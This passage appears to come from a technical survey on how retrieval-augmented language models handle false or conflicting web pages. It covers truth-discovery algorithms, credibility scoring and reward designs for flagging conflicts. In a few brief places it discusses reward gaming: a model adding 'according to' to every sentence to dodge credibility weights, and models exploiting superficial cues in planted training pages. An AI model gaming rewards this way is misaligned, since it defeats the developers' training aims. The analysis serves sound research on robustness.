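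A model can also repeat a false page because it doesn't know the right answer, which can be mistaken for excessive trust in the page. Li and colleagues largely ruled this out by using questions that every untrained model could answer. *EchoSpec* used much harder questions, on which the models scored only 17% to 26% even without false passages.

A search agent may also repeat a false page because it never finds the true one. In *EchoSpec*, false passages filled the top search results, and agents often stopped searching once they found one that gave an answer. With eight false passages, agents gave the false answer 25% to 34% of the time when they retrieved the true passage and 70% to 85% of the time when they didn't. The agents that retrieved it may have been working on easier questions, but the gap suggests that much of the repetition came from stopping the search too soon.

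Further training can change a model's behaviour even when it doesn't reward trust. *Beyond Belief* (2026) trained a model to respond to messages that asked it to take an action. Training on genuine requests alone made the model more willing to act than it was before. A study of grounding rewards therefore needs a control model that receives the same amount of training without the grounding reward.

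### An experiment to isolate the reward

Researchers could measure the effect of a grounding reward by training copies of one model that differ only in that term. The total reward would be

$$R = A + wG$$

where *A* scores the answer's general quality, *G* is the share of claims that their cited pages support, and *w* is the weight on grounding. One copy would have *w* = 0 and another a positive weight. Everything else, including the questions, search engine, prompt and number of training steps, would stay the same. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) already uses a reward in which the grounding term has its own adjustable weight. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared four reward methods on three base models in a single setup, so the scale is realistic.

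The choice of *A* matters because, if it requires a match with a known true answer, it will penalize many of the errors that *G* allows. A judge's rating of helpfulness would be closer to how developers train agents to write open-ended reports, so researchers could run the comparison with both versions of *A*. They could also train a third copy with its grounding scores shuffled between attempts. Its rewards would vary just as much, but the shuffled scores would carry no information about grounding.

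The training pages should come from ordinary searches and include none of the planted test pages. Otherwise, the experiment would repeat the studies that trained models directly on false passages. Further runs could increase the share of false pages in training to see how much the result depends on that share.

Researchers would first find one set of questions that every copy answers correctly without a page, and another that no copy can answer without one. They would then ask each question in five ways: with no page, an accurate page, a plausible false page, an absurd false page, and both an accurate and a false page. Accurate and false pages should have the same wording apart from the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) shows why this matters. When passages with and without the answer came from different datasets, models seemed to use the dataset a passage came from as a cue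 for whether to answer.

The main measure would be how often a model plainly asserts the planted falsehood. Attributed claims, warnings, refusals and other wrong answers should each have a separate count, because a simple search for the false answer would treat a warning as a failure. Let $F_w$ be the rate of plain assertion for the copy trained with weight *w*. The effect of the grounding term is then

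$$[F_w(\text{false page}) - F_w(\text{no page})] - [F_0(\text{false page}) - F_0(\text{no page})]$$

If the false page raised the rate of asserting the falsehood from 2% to 52% in the copy with the grounding term, and from 1% to 41% in the other copy, the effect would be 50 − 40 = 10 points. Khan and Bhuyan used the same kind of calculation for citations. With about 500 questions in each dataset, they could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points. Training runs also vary by chance. In *EchoSpec*, the rate of switching to the false answer varied by about 4.5 points either way across three runs of the same method. An experiment with one run per reward could therefore easily miss a modest effect or find one that isn't there.

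Researchers should run each test with a strict prompt, a neutral one and one in which the user asks for the true answer. If the grounding term increases repetition only under the strict prompt, the model has probably learned to follow instructions more closely. If repetition increases even when the user asks for the truth, the model has probably learned to rely on pages too much. Researchers should also run each test with fixed pages and with free searching. An increase that appears only with free searching would suggest that the reward changed when the agent stops searching.

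## Can a system work out which sources to trust?

To weigh conflicting pages, a system needs an estimate of *source credibility*, which is how likely a source is to be right on a given matter. It can estimate this by comparing many sources across many facts. This works fairly well when the sources report simple facts independently, but it can fail when they copy one another. Language models can also use credibility scores that someone else supplies, but their answers are then only as reliable as those scores.

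### Estimating trust and truth together

Database researchers call this problem *truth discovery*. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the principle behind most of the methods, which is that a source that often gives true information gets a high reliability score, and a claim from reliable sources is more likely to be true. Neither the sources' reliability nor the truth of their claims is known at the start, so the methods begin with a guess and alternate between estimating each from the other until the estimates stop changing.

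Yin, Han and Yu introduced an influential early method, TruthFinder, in 2007. In its basic form, each round has two steps. The first calculates the confidence *s* in each claim *f* from the trust *t* in the sources *w* that make it:

$$s(f) = 1 - \prod_{w \text{ makes } f} (1 - t(w))$$

If sources err independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is the product of their individual chances of being wrong. The second step sets the trust in each source to the average confidence in its claims.

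Suppose five sources report on a flood. The council says it damaged 240 homes, two blogs say 300, and a newspaper and a radio station give no figure. The sources also report five other facts, such as the number of closed roads. The council, newspaper and radio station agree on all five, while the blogs disagree with them and with each other. Every source starts with a trust score of 0.5.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
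|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in 240 homes | | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Confidence in 300 homes | | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Confidence in each of the five shared answers | | 0.88 | 0.997 |
| Confidence in each answer that only one blog gives | | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Trust in the council | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Trust in the newspaper and the radio station | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.997 |
| Trust in each blog | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

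In the first round, 300 has the higher confidence, 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, because two sources give it. But the council's five other answers have three supporters each, so its trust rises to (0.5 + 5 × 0.875) / 6 = 0.81. In the second round, 240 has a confidence of 0.81, equal to the council's trust, and 300 has 1 − 0.46² = 0.79, so 240 now leads even though a majority vote would have chosen 300.

Every number in the table rises, even for the blogs, because the basic formula has nothing that counts against a claim. The full version of TruthFinder adds a dampening factor and lets similar values support each other, but its scores can still be far too high. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava ran it without the similarity feature on listings from online bookshops. TruthFinder estimated the shops' average accuracy at 0.91, but a check against the books' covers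 gave 0.54.

Agreement also can't always separate a good source from a bad one. Li, Gao and colleagues illustrate truth discovery with a table of three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. Two sources list Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace, so a majority vote gives Kenya, while the table's truth discovery row gives the correct answer, Hawaii. But the source that lists Hawaii has the same record of agreement as one of the sources that list Kenya. These two agree with each other on three politicians, and each agrees with the third source on one and with no other source on two. A method given only this table would have no basis for preferring Hawaii. It would need more facts or a few answers that had already been checked.

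### Sources that copy each other

The flood example gives a different result if Blog B copied everything from Blog A. All six of their answers then appear in two sources, so each gets a confidence of 0.75 in the first round, and trust in both blogs rises to 0.75. In the second round, confidence in 300 homes rises to 1 − 0.25² = 0.94, higher than confidence in 240, which is still 0.81. The formula counts the copy as independent support, so the blogs' shared errors make both of them seem more reliable.

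False stories do spread this way. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives the example of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava detect copying from shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two accurate sources will often agree without any contact, but two independent sources will rarely make the same error. They express this as a formula, which in terms of odds says that the odds of copying between two sources are

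$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon+c\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{k_t}\left(\frac{cn+\varepsilon-c\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k_f}(1-c)^{k_d}$$

α is the prior probability of copying, ε is the error rate, *n* is the number of possible wrong answers and *c* is the share of its answers that a copier copies. The two sources give the same true answer $k_t$ times, the same false answer $k_f$ times and different answers $k_d$ times.

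For the bookshops, the researchers set α and ε to 0.2, *n* to 100 and *c* to 0.8. Each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false answer by about 400, and each disagreement by 0.2. If two shops agree on five true answers, there is a 38% chance that one copied the other. If one of the five is false, the chance is over 99%.

Finding the copiers requires an estimate of which answers are false, and that estimate depends on which sources are copiers, so this method also works in rounds. It then gives copied answers less weight. An original source has one vote, and a source that copies from one other has 1 − *c*, or 0.2 with these settings.

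This may not be enough to fix an error. In the earlier example, three news sites reported 300 damaged homes and a council correctly reported 240. If two of the sites had copied the third, the false figure would still get 1.4 votes to the council's 1. The method would also have to learn, from other facts, that the council is more accurate.

The bookshop data covered 877 shops and 1,263 books, and the task was to work out each book's authors. On 100 books with known authors, a majority vote was right 71% of the time. Weighting shops by accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copying to 83%, and doing both to 87%. TruthFinder scored 83%.

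The researchers also simulated deliberate deception to count how many dishonest sources it took to make one false answer win against 25 other sources, only five of them independent. When the dishonest sources copied everything from a single leader, even 1,000 of them failed, because the copying was obvious. But four were enough when the leader was right about everything else and the rest copied it 80% of the time. Making five false answers win took more than 700 sources. The method is therefore weakest against a group that builds a good record and then lies about one thing, which a propaganda network could do by mixing its stories with accurate news.

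### Stock prices and flight times

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, tested about 15 of these methods on real websites. In 2011, they collected stock data from 55 sites and flight data from 38. The sites gave more than one value for 70% of the items, although the researchers had expected both sets of data to be fairly clean.

The table shows how often several methods chose the correct value on one day. For flights, the researchers treated the airlines' own sites as correct. For stocks, they used a vote among five well-known financial sites, so some of the values counted as correct could be wrong.

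| Method | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Majority vote, after removing known copiers | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| TruthFinder, given each site's measured accuracy | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| AccuCopy, which looks for copying | 89.2% | 94.3% |
| AccuCopy, given measured accuracy and known copiers | 95.8% | 96.0% |

On flight data, TruthFinder did worse than a simple vote. The two largest groups of copying sites were right only 71% and 53% of the time, but they agreed with each other so often that the method gave them high trust scores and gave low scores to the sites that disagreed. When the researchers supplied each site's measured accuracy, the same method beat the vote by 9 points, so the problem was how it estimated trust rather than how it used trust to choose an answer.

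AccuCopy, which builds on the copy-detection method described above, solved this problem for flights, but on stocks it did worse than a vote. It treated slightly different numbers as errors, so sites that rounded a figure in the same way looked like copiers. No method was best on both datasets.

These results suggest that a little checked data could help a great deal. A developer could check a sample of each source's claims by hand and use the results as a starting point, as Li, Dong and colleagues propose.

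### Knowledge-Based Trust

Stock and flight sites put their data in fields, but most web pages are written in prose. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, extended truth discovery to such pages. Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion facts from over two billion pages, in a standard three-part form such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The researchers used these facts to estimate the accuracy of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

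The extraction programs made far more errors than the pages did. In one example from the paper, five programs read eight pages and extract "USA" as Obama's nationality 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. Four of the pages actually give his nationality as USA, two give it as Kenya and two don't mention it. A method that assumed the programs had read every page correctly would produce a tie and would also attribute the programs' mistakes to accurate pages.

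Their model therefore jointly estimates what each page really states, which statements are true, and how accurate each page and program is. It assumes a page with accuracy *A* gives the true value with probability *A*, and each of *n* false values with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. It also assumes only one value can be true, so evidence for one lowers the probability of the others, which it does not do in TruthFinder's basic formula.

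To check the scores, the researchers took 100 websites that the model had rated above 0.9 and examined ten facts from each. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the facts were trivial or off-topic, or because the programs had extracted them wrongly. For example, a site about Hindi films could get a high score by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi.

The scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Popularity is therefore a poor indicator of accuracy, at least for facts of this kind.

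Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues still could not compare billions of sources for shared errors, so a site that copied widely repeated errors could have received a higher score than it deserved. The method also needs several facts from each source, and the programs found only one fact on each of more than a billion pages. A good record on birthplaces and nationalities also doesn't tell us much about whether a site's medical advice is reliable.

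### Giving a language model credibility scores

A model that answers a question from a few pages usually can't use truth discovery directly, because the pages share too few facts. Instead, it can use a reliability score for each page that comes from elsewhere. The main approaches are to put the scores in the prompt, use them to change how the model reads the pages, or treat each page's answer as a vote weighted by its score.

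Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each document. They calculate it as

$$\text{credibility} = \min\left(\max\left(R - \left\lfloor \frac{T}{\text{threshold}} \right\rfloor, 1\right), S\right)$$

where *R* is the document's relevance and *S* is the reliability of its source, both from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and *T* is its age when the user asks the question. Suppose that facts on a subject stay current for a month. A highly relevant article from a reliable source that is six weeks old drops one level, to medium. A document therefore gets a low label if it is off-topic, old or from a poor source, and the model can't tell which.

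Without training, models made little use of the labels, so the researchers fine-tuned them on answers with explanations that took the labels into account. They then tested the models on 480 news quiz questions, each with a set of articles, three-quarters of them fake. Llama 2 7B answered 18% of the questions correctly without labels, 21% with labels and 44% with labels after this training. But a version trained on similar data without labels or explanations reached 38% when given labels in the test. Most of the gain may therefore have come from ordinary practice at answering questions from documents.

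The labels in this test were also unusually good, because the researchers had commissioned the fake articles and marked them as unreliable. To measure the effect of poor labels, they compared a search tool's labels with perfect ones on three other sets of questions. Perfect labels raised the 7B model's accuracy by 14.4 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.9 to 28.6 points. These labels marked which documents contained the evidence, not which were true, so the comparison shows how sensitive the model is to bad labels but not how well it handles misinformation.

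Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, change the model's attention instead. As a language model writes, components called attention heads decide how much weight to give to each earlier piece of text. CrAM multiplies the weights on a document by its normalised credibility score:

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min(S)}{\max(S) - \min(S)}$$

It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If three documents score 10, 7 and 1, their multipliers are 1, 0.67 and 0. The affected heads give no weight to the lowest-scoring document, even when its score is only slightly below the others. With scores of 10, 9 and 8, the multipliers are 1, 0.5 and 0.

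Changing every head harms the model, so CrAM changes only the heads with the largest effect on false answers. To find them, the researchers gave the model questions with one false document, made one head at a time ignore it, and measured how far the probability of the false answer fell.

In the main test, each question came with four Wikipedia passages and one false news-style article. The scores were either perfect (10 for each passage and 1 for the article) or assigned by GPT-3.5. The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

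| Condition | Qwen 1.5 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages only | 55.3% | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| False article added, no scores | 25.0% | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-3.5's scores in the prompt | 29.7% | 20.5% | 49.5% |
| Documents with low GPT-3.5 scores removed | 49.5% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| CrAM with GPT-3.5's scores | 52.1% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| CrAM with perfect scores | 52.9% | 59.9% | 64.4% |

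With perfect scores, CrAM has no clear advantage over deleting the false article, which would restore the results in the first row. CrAM is more useful when the scores are noisy, because deleting a document over a wrong score loses all its evidence, while CrAM usually only reduces its influence. With GPT-3.5's scores, CrAM beat deletion by 1.4 to 4.5 points across this test and a second set of questions. Replacing perfect scores with GPT-3.5's lowered CrAM's accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points.

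Real web pages would probably be harder to score. GPT-3.5 also wrote the false articles, and all the other documents came from Wikipedia, so differences in style could have made them easy to spot. Some false articles also revealed the right answer by denying it, as in "not Roentgen, but Einstein". CrAM needs access to the model's internal workings, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

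*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) brings the ideas of truth discovery to language models more directly. Its system estimates how reliable each source is, searches the sources separately, and takes a vote on the answer in which reliable sources count for more. A vote like this can protect a lone accurate source, but it depends heavily on the estimates. For a yes-or-no question and sources that err independently, the ideal weight for a source that is right with probability *p* is

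$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, which is more than the combined weight of 2.03 for five sources that are each right 60% of the time. If the system underestimates the first source's reliability as 80%, that source's weight falls to 1.39 and the other five outweigh it.

More recently, *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that estimates credibility from the documents the model has retrieved. It assumes that credible documents are closer in meaning to other credible documents, so a document scores well if it agrees with the rest. The method can then pass the scores to a closed model or adjust the attention of an open one. It needs no hand-labelled data or record of a source's past accuracy, and the researchers report that it still works well when many of the documents are unreliable. But three copies of a false story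 would presumably raise each other's scores, as the blogs did in the flood example.

### Ratings of whole sites

The simplest source of a score is a list that rates whole websites, but even an accurate rating can mislead on a single claim. Suppose that one site is right 95% of the time and another 70%, and they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the better site is right with probability

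$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.70} = 0.89$$

A system that always followed the better site would still be wrong in 11% of these disagreements.

Li, Dong and colleagues found such cases on the flight sites. Orbitz was 98% accurate overall but gave the wrong scheduled departure time for one American Airlines flight. FlightAware gave the right departure time for the same flight but the wrong arrival time, and it often got scheduled arrivals wrong. A single rating for FlightAware would be too low for departures and too high for arrivals.

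Rating each source separately for each kind of fact can help. Over a month, this raised the average accuracy of one method from 86.6% to 95.6% on flights and from 93.2% to 94.1% on stocks. But on one of those days, it lowered accuracy on flights by about one percentage point. Narrower ratings are based on fewer examples, so they are less certain.

Some apparent errors come from different definitions. Bloomberg's values matched the reference values for only 83% of stock items, compared with 91% to 94% for the other four well-known financial sites. The researchers suggest that Bloomberg may calculate some statistics, such as earnings per share, differently. Lowering its rating for this would penalize it for values that were correct by its own definition.

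A site's rating also can't show whether a particular page is out of date. Copilot's mistake about a bird flu vaccine trial came from a 2006 article by the BBC, which would score well on most lists. Ratings are probably most useful as a starting estimate, which a system can adjust for the page's date, subject and evidence. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) examines the reverse, using the credibility of single articles over time to predict that of the whole site.

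### Can language models rate sources?

Human experts can rate only a small part of the web, so a developer might ask a language model to rate sources. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared reliability ratings of news outlets by Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 with those from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which both use human experts. The study also examined the models' judgments of political leaning.

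They also found that the models associate credibility with particular features of language. These features could be useful clues, since sensational wording may well be more common on unreliable sites. But relying on them could also lead a model to trust a propaganda site that imitates a newspaper's style, or to distrust an accurate local site with clumsy writing.

Agreement with expert ratings is only indirect evidence that a model can judge accuracy. A model's training data may have included the ratings or articles about them. The model could then match the experts on famous outlets but do much worse on obscure sites, where developers most need its help. A fairer test would use new or little-known sites and check a sample of their claims.

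Political bias is harder to measure than average accuracy. Suppose experts give a left-leaning group of outlets and a right-leaning group the same average reliability, 75 out of 100. If a model gives the left-leaning group 80 and the right-leaning group 65, it favours the left-leaning outlets by 15 points relative to the experts. The model could still match the experts closely overall, because most differences between outlets have nothing to do with politics. But this comparison treats the experts as neutral, and people who distrust the experts will see any bias the model shares with them as a fault in both.

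Checking the outlets' claims would partly avoid this problem, as it did for flight times. But someone would still have to choose which claims to check, and an outlet that makes no false claims can still mislead its readers by leaving out important facts.

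## How can a reward favour flagging conflicts and judging reliability?

To favour answers that warn about bad pages or judge their reliability, a reward must measure more than whether each claim matches its cited page. Developers can reward correct answers, plant false pages in training, credit answers that report a conflict, give more weight to support from credible sources, or reward accurate statements of confidence. In experiments, several of these designs made models repeat fewer false claims. Each design can also teach models a new bad habit, and most need questions with known answers.

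### Adding marks for the right answer

In the earlier flood example, three news sites copied a figure of 300 damaged homes, which the council later corrected to 240. A reward that checked claims against cited pages gave full marks to an answer that repeated the error and lower marks to one that judged between the figures. Suppose the developer knows the true figure and adds up to one point for correctness. An answer that settles on 240 gets the full point, one that settles on 300 gets nothing, and one that reports both without choosing gets half a point.

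| Answer | Support | Correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts 300 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reports both | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Reports both and says 240 is right | 2/3 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Reports both and says 300 is right | 2/3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Asserts 240 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Flagging the conflict now scores higher than repeating the error, and adding the right judgement raises the score further. But an answer that asserts 240 and never mentions 300 scores highest, which serves a user who has seen 300 in the news poorly. The answer that includes the judgement loses a third of a point because no page supports the judgement. If the verifier accepted the judgement as a summary of cited claims, that answer would tie with the plain assertion, but the model would still gain nothing by mentioning the news reports.

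The half point for reporting both figures is a design choice, and changing it alters the ranking. With no credit, an answer that reports both figures scores 1, the same as one that repeats the error. With a credit of 0.75, it scores 1.75, more than the answer with the right judgement.

The credit also determines how sure the model should be before it commits. Let *h* be the credit and *p* the model's chance of picking the right figure. Reporting both scores 1 + *h*, and adding a judgement scores 2/3 + *p* on average, so the judgement pays only if

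$$p > h + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With *h* at 0.5, the model should be at least 83% sure before making a judgement. With *h* at 0.25, 58% is enough, and with *h* at 2/3 or more, a judgement is never worth making. A plain assertion scores 1 + *p*, so it beats reporting both whenever *p* is above *h*. A model that is only 60% sure of 240 therefore does best by asserting it without a warning.

### Charging for wrong answers

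Deducting marks for errors makes guessing less attractive. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect 2*p* − 1 from answering, so it should answer when *p* is above 50%. If declining earns *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + *a*)/2.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tried several reward values for declining to answer. The table shows the model's results with retrieved documents.

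| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When the reward penalised declining to answer as much as an error, the model gave the most correct answers but almost never admitted that it didn't know. Making the reward for declining neutral halved the errors but lowered correct answers by 3.7 points. Raising it to 0.5 removed another 3.6 points of errors but lowered correct answers by 6.1 points. Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral value because their main measure subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, but a medical service might reasonably prefer 0.5.

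The thresholds in the table are approximate because of how the training algorithm handles scores. Yang and colleagues analyse a similar reward, in which a wrong answer scores −λ and declining scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score when *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). The standard version of Group Relative Policy Optimization divides by the spread of a group's scores, which cancels out λ when no attempt in the group is right. If two of six attempts decline and the other four are wrong, declining gets +1.41 after the division and a wrong answer gets −0.71, whether λ is 0.1 or 10. With λ at 0.1, the model should have answered whenever it was more than 9% sure, but within 50 training steps the standard version made it decline 61–79% of the questions it had the evidence to answer. Yang and colleagues fixed this by leaving out the division.

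TruthRL has no separate score for an answer that flags a conflict, such as one that reports both 300 and 240 with their sources. A judge would probably treat that answer as a refusal, so it would get the same score as "I don't know", which tells the user much less. A developer who wants warnings would have to score them separately, as in the flood example.

### Training on true and false pages

A correctness reward can teach a model to doubt pages only if some training pages are wrong. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) define *situated faithfulness* as giving the right answer whether the attached page is right or wrong. They tested each question with a true page and with a false one, then averaged the two accuracies. A model that always copied the page would score 50%. The highest possible score is halfway between 100% and the model's accuracy without a page,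 since a false page can't help with a question the model doesn't know.

GPT-4o answered 70.8% of the questions correctly without a page, but scored 53.9% when the researchers simply attached one. Warning it in the prompt about possible errors and asking it to weigh the page against its own knowledge raised the score by up to 24.2 points. Llama 3 8B gained much less from such prompts, so the researchers trained it.

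Their method uses direct preference optimization on pairs of explanations that the model wrote. When the model's own answer was wrong, they got the preferred explanation by giving it a true page and asking it to explain why the page was right. They got the rejected one by telling the model that the page was wrong and asking it to argue for its own answer. When the model's answer was right, the explanation defending that answer was preferred and the one defending the page was rejected.

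In one test, a false page claimed that Richard Daley had been mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years. Before training, the model wrote that Daley had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976 but still answered "Philadelphia", because the page was so detailed. After training, it used the same dates to reject the page.

Training raised Llama's average score to 62.4%, from 53.5% with a similar reasoning prompt and 51.0% with the page simply attached. An untrained rule scored 58.7% by keeping the model's own answer when its confidence was high enough and otherwise using the page's answer.

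The next table compares the trained model with the untrained model that had the page attached. Training raises accuracy on false pages but lowers it on true ones, a drop that the average conceals. Training therefore helps overall only if false pages are common enough, and the last column shows how common they would have to be.

| Questions | Used in training | With a true page | With a false page | Helps if false pages exceed |
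|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | Yes | 89.8% → 87.5% | 9.7% → 71.6% | 4% |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 96.0% → 85.3% | 12.0% → 61.0% | 18% |
| PopQA | Yes | 98.3% → 89.3% | 14.3% → 42.7% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | Yes | 87.3% → 76.3% | 12.0% → 36.0% | 31% |
| ClashEval | No | 88.0% → 86.3% | 10.7% → 13.3% | 40% |
| FreshQA | No | 91.3% → 70.0% | 2.7% → 29.3% | 44% |

Half of the pages in the test were false, far more than an ordinary search is likely to return. If one page in ten were false, this training would lower accuracy on every set except RedditQA, whose false pages are real Reddit posts with factual mistakes.

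In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) prove that this problem affects every fixed rule for choosing between a page and stored knowledge. If only the share of correct pages changes, the rule's expected score moves in a straight line between its score on false pages and its score on true ones. A system that knows the share can adapt, so it does at least as well as any fixed rule at every share. The mix of true and false pages in training therefore also teaches a model how suspicious to be, and that level of suspicion may be wrong for another subject.

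Pham and Tran also show why noticing a conflict isn't enough to resolve it. AdaCAD, an existing method, measures how far a page shifts the model's predictions and favours the page more when the shift is large. In their tests, the shift was about the same size whether or not the model's own answer was right. When a false page contradicted something the model knew, the model answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% of the time without AdaCAD.

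Their own system has the model write separate notes from its own knowledge, and a small trained component estimates how reliable each note is. The model then reports both the page's claims and its own knowledge. A final step chooses one answer or declines to answer, using an estimate of how often pages are right. On their benchmark, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones was 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. The advantage disappeared when the model lacked knowledge of the subject. In the mixed tests, the researchers gave the system the true share of correct pages, which a real search system would have to estimate.

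### Planting false pages in a search

A search agent also has to learn to keep looking after it finds a false page. Yang and colleagues, whose tests of repeated false claims came up earlier, also trained agents to do this in a method called EchoSpec. They changed the searchable collection in five ways and set the right response to each:

- They added copies of the passage that states the true answer. The answer stays the same.
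- They added paraphrases of a false claim. The answer stays the same.
- They added paraphrases of the true claim, with the same wording apart from the answer. The answer stays the same.
- They edited the original passage to state a different answer. The agent should give the new one.
- They removed every passage that states the answer. The agent should decline.

The paraphrases of the true claim stop the agent from learning that anything repeated, or written in a certain style, is false. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained the agent on successful searches by a larger model that had received hints about where to look.

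With eight false passages, the trained Qwen 2.5 7B switched from a correct answer to the false one 28.9% of the time, down from 58.8%. It also found the original passage in 26% of searches, up from 7%. The improvement held with two search engines not used in training. But the questions were hard, and the model still answered only 16.7% correctly with eight false passages, up from 5.5%.

The example searches were essential. Without them, the agent switched to the false answer 69.4% of the time, and with them but no reinforcement learning, 47.2%. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation from a much simpler setting in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained tiny language models on a puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest, but after two or three failures the player should switch to a hammer. When the models rarely switched at the right moment,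 reinforcement learning made them do so even less often. A model had about an even chance of learning to switch if its training run was expected to include roughly 35 groups of attempts with at least one successful switch.

The same difficulty may apply to flagging, since many models seldom flag conflicts unprompted. Suppose a model successfully flags a conflict in 1% of attempts and each group has eight attempts. About 8% of the groups would contain a success, so it would take around 450 groups with conflicting pages to reach 35 successes. The threshold probably differs for large models, but a developer could check how often a model already flags conflicts and supply examples if the rate is very low.

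Planted pages can also be recognisable by superficial features. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple rule based on date format, length and leftover website code identified 90.5% of the documents they had written for their own training data, with no false alarms. A model could use such clues to do well in training without learning anything about reliability. The researchers therefore matched the format of each planted document to the real ones around it and added the same number of planted documents to every question.

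### Rubrics that credit reporting a conflict

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and it can ask for a warning directly. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a judge model scores each criterion from 0 to 4, sometimes with supporting evidence attached. The reward is the weighted average

$$R = \frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $s_r$ is the score on criterion *r*, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and $w_r$ is its weight. A rubric for the flood question could give a weight of 2 to identifying 240 as the right figure, 1 to reporting both figures with their sources, and 1 to explaining why the council's figure is more reliable. An answer that asserts 300 would get 0, and one that only reports both figures would get 0.25. Asserting 240 would get 0.5, and an answer that meets all three criteria would get 1. Unlike the correctness mark on its own, this rubric ranks a full explanation above a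 bare assertion of the right figure.

The person or model writing the rubric has to know about the conflict, though. A judge trained to look for conflicts in whatever pages the model retrieved is a more general approach. Zhao and colleagues trained a small judge, based on Qwen3 4B, to apply their six checks on citations, independent sources and conflicts. Its verdict on where an answer first failed was right for 83.9% of 1,160 test answers. They then used it as the only reward to train Qwen3 8B, which answered each question from a fixed set of pages.

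After 200 training steps, the average score from a separate, stronger judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 7. Much of the improvement was in basic citation. The number of answers, out of 512, that failed the first check for a relevant citation fell from 186 to 20. The model's handling of conflicts seems to have improved much less. Before training, 39% of the 161 answers that reached the check for missed conflicts failed it. Afterwards, 35% of the 316 that reached it failed. The later group may include harder cases, so the comparison is rough. The share of answers that passed every check doubled, but only from 4.9% to 9.8%.

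The rubric's check on how an answer describes a consensus can discourage exaggerated disagreement, but the trained judge was least accurate on this check. It scored 0.71 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, compared with 0.98 for deciding whether an answer properly attributed a real disagreement. Training a model with this judge might therefore penalise needless hedging less reliably than sloppy attribution.

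### Weighting support by credibility

A developer who has estimates of source credibility can give more weight to support from reliable pages. Suppose the council's credibility is 0.9 and the news sites' is 0.6, and the reward scores each supported claim by its source's credibility, then averages the scores. Asserting 300 scores 0.6 and asserting 240 scores 0.9. Reporting both figures scores only 0.75, because "news reports give 300" gets only 0.6 for its source even though it accurately describes the reports.

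The reward could instead apply the credibility weights only to plain assertions and give an attributed claim full marks if it matches its source. Reporting both figures would then score 1, but so would "According to news reports, the flood damaged 300 homes", which doesn't mention the council. The model could avoid the weights by adding "according to" to every sentence, so this design also needs a correctness mark or a rubric.

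It also risks teaching deference to famous publishers. If a rating list gave the news sites 0.9 and the council 0.6, the reward would favour 300. Similarly, the last check in the rubric from Zhao and colleagues fails an answer that prefers a less authoritative source, so it could penalise a model for siding with an obscure page that was right.

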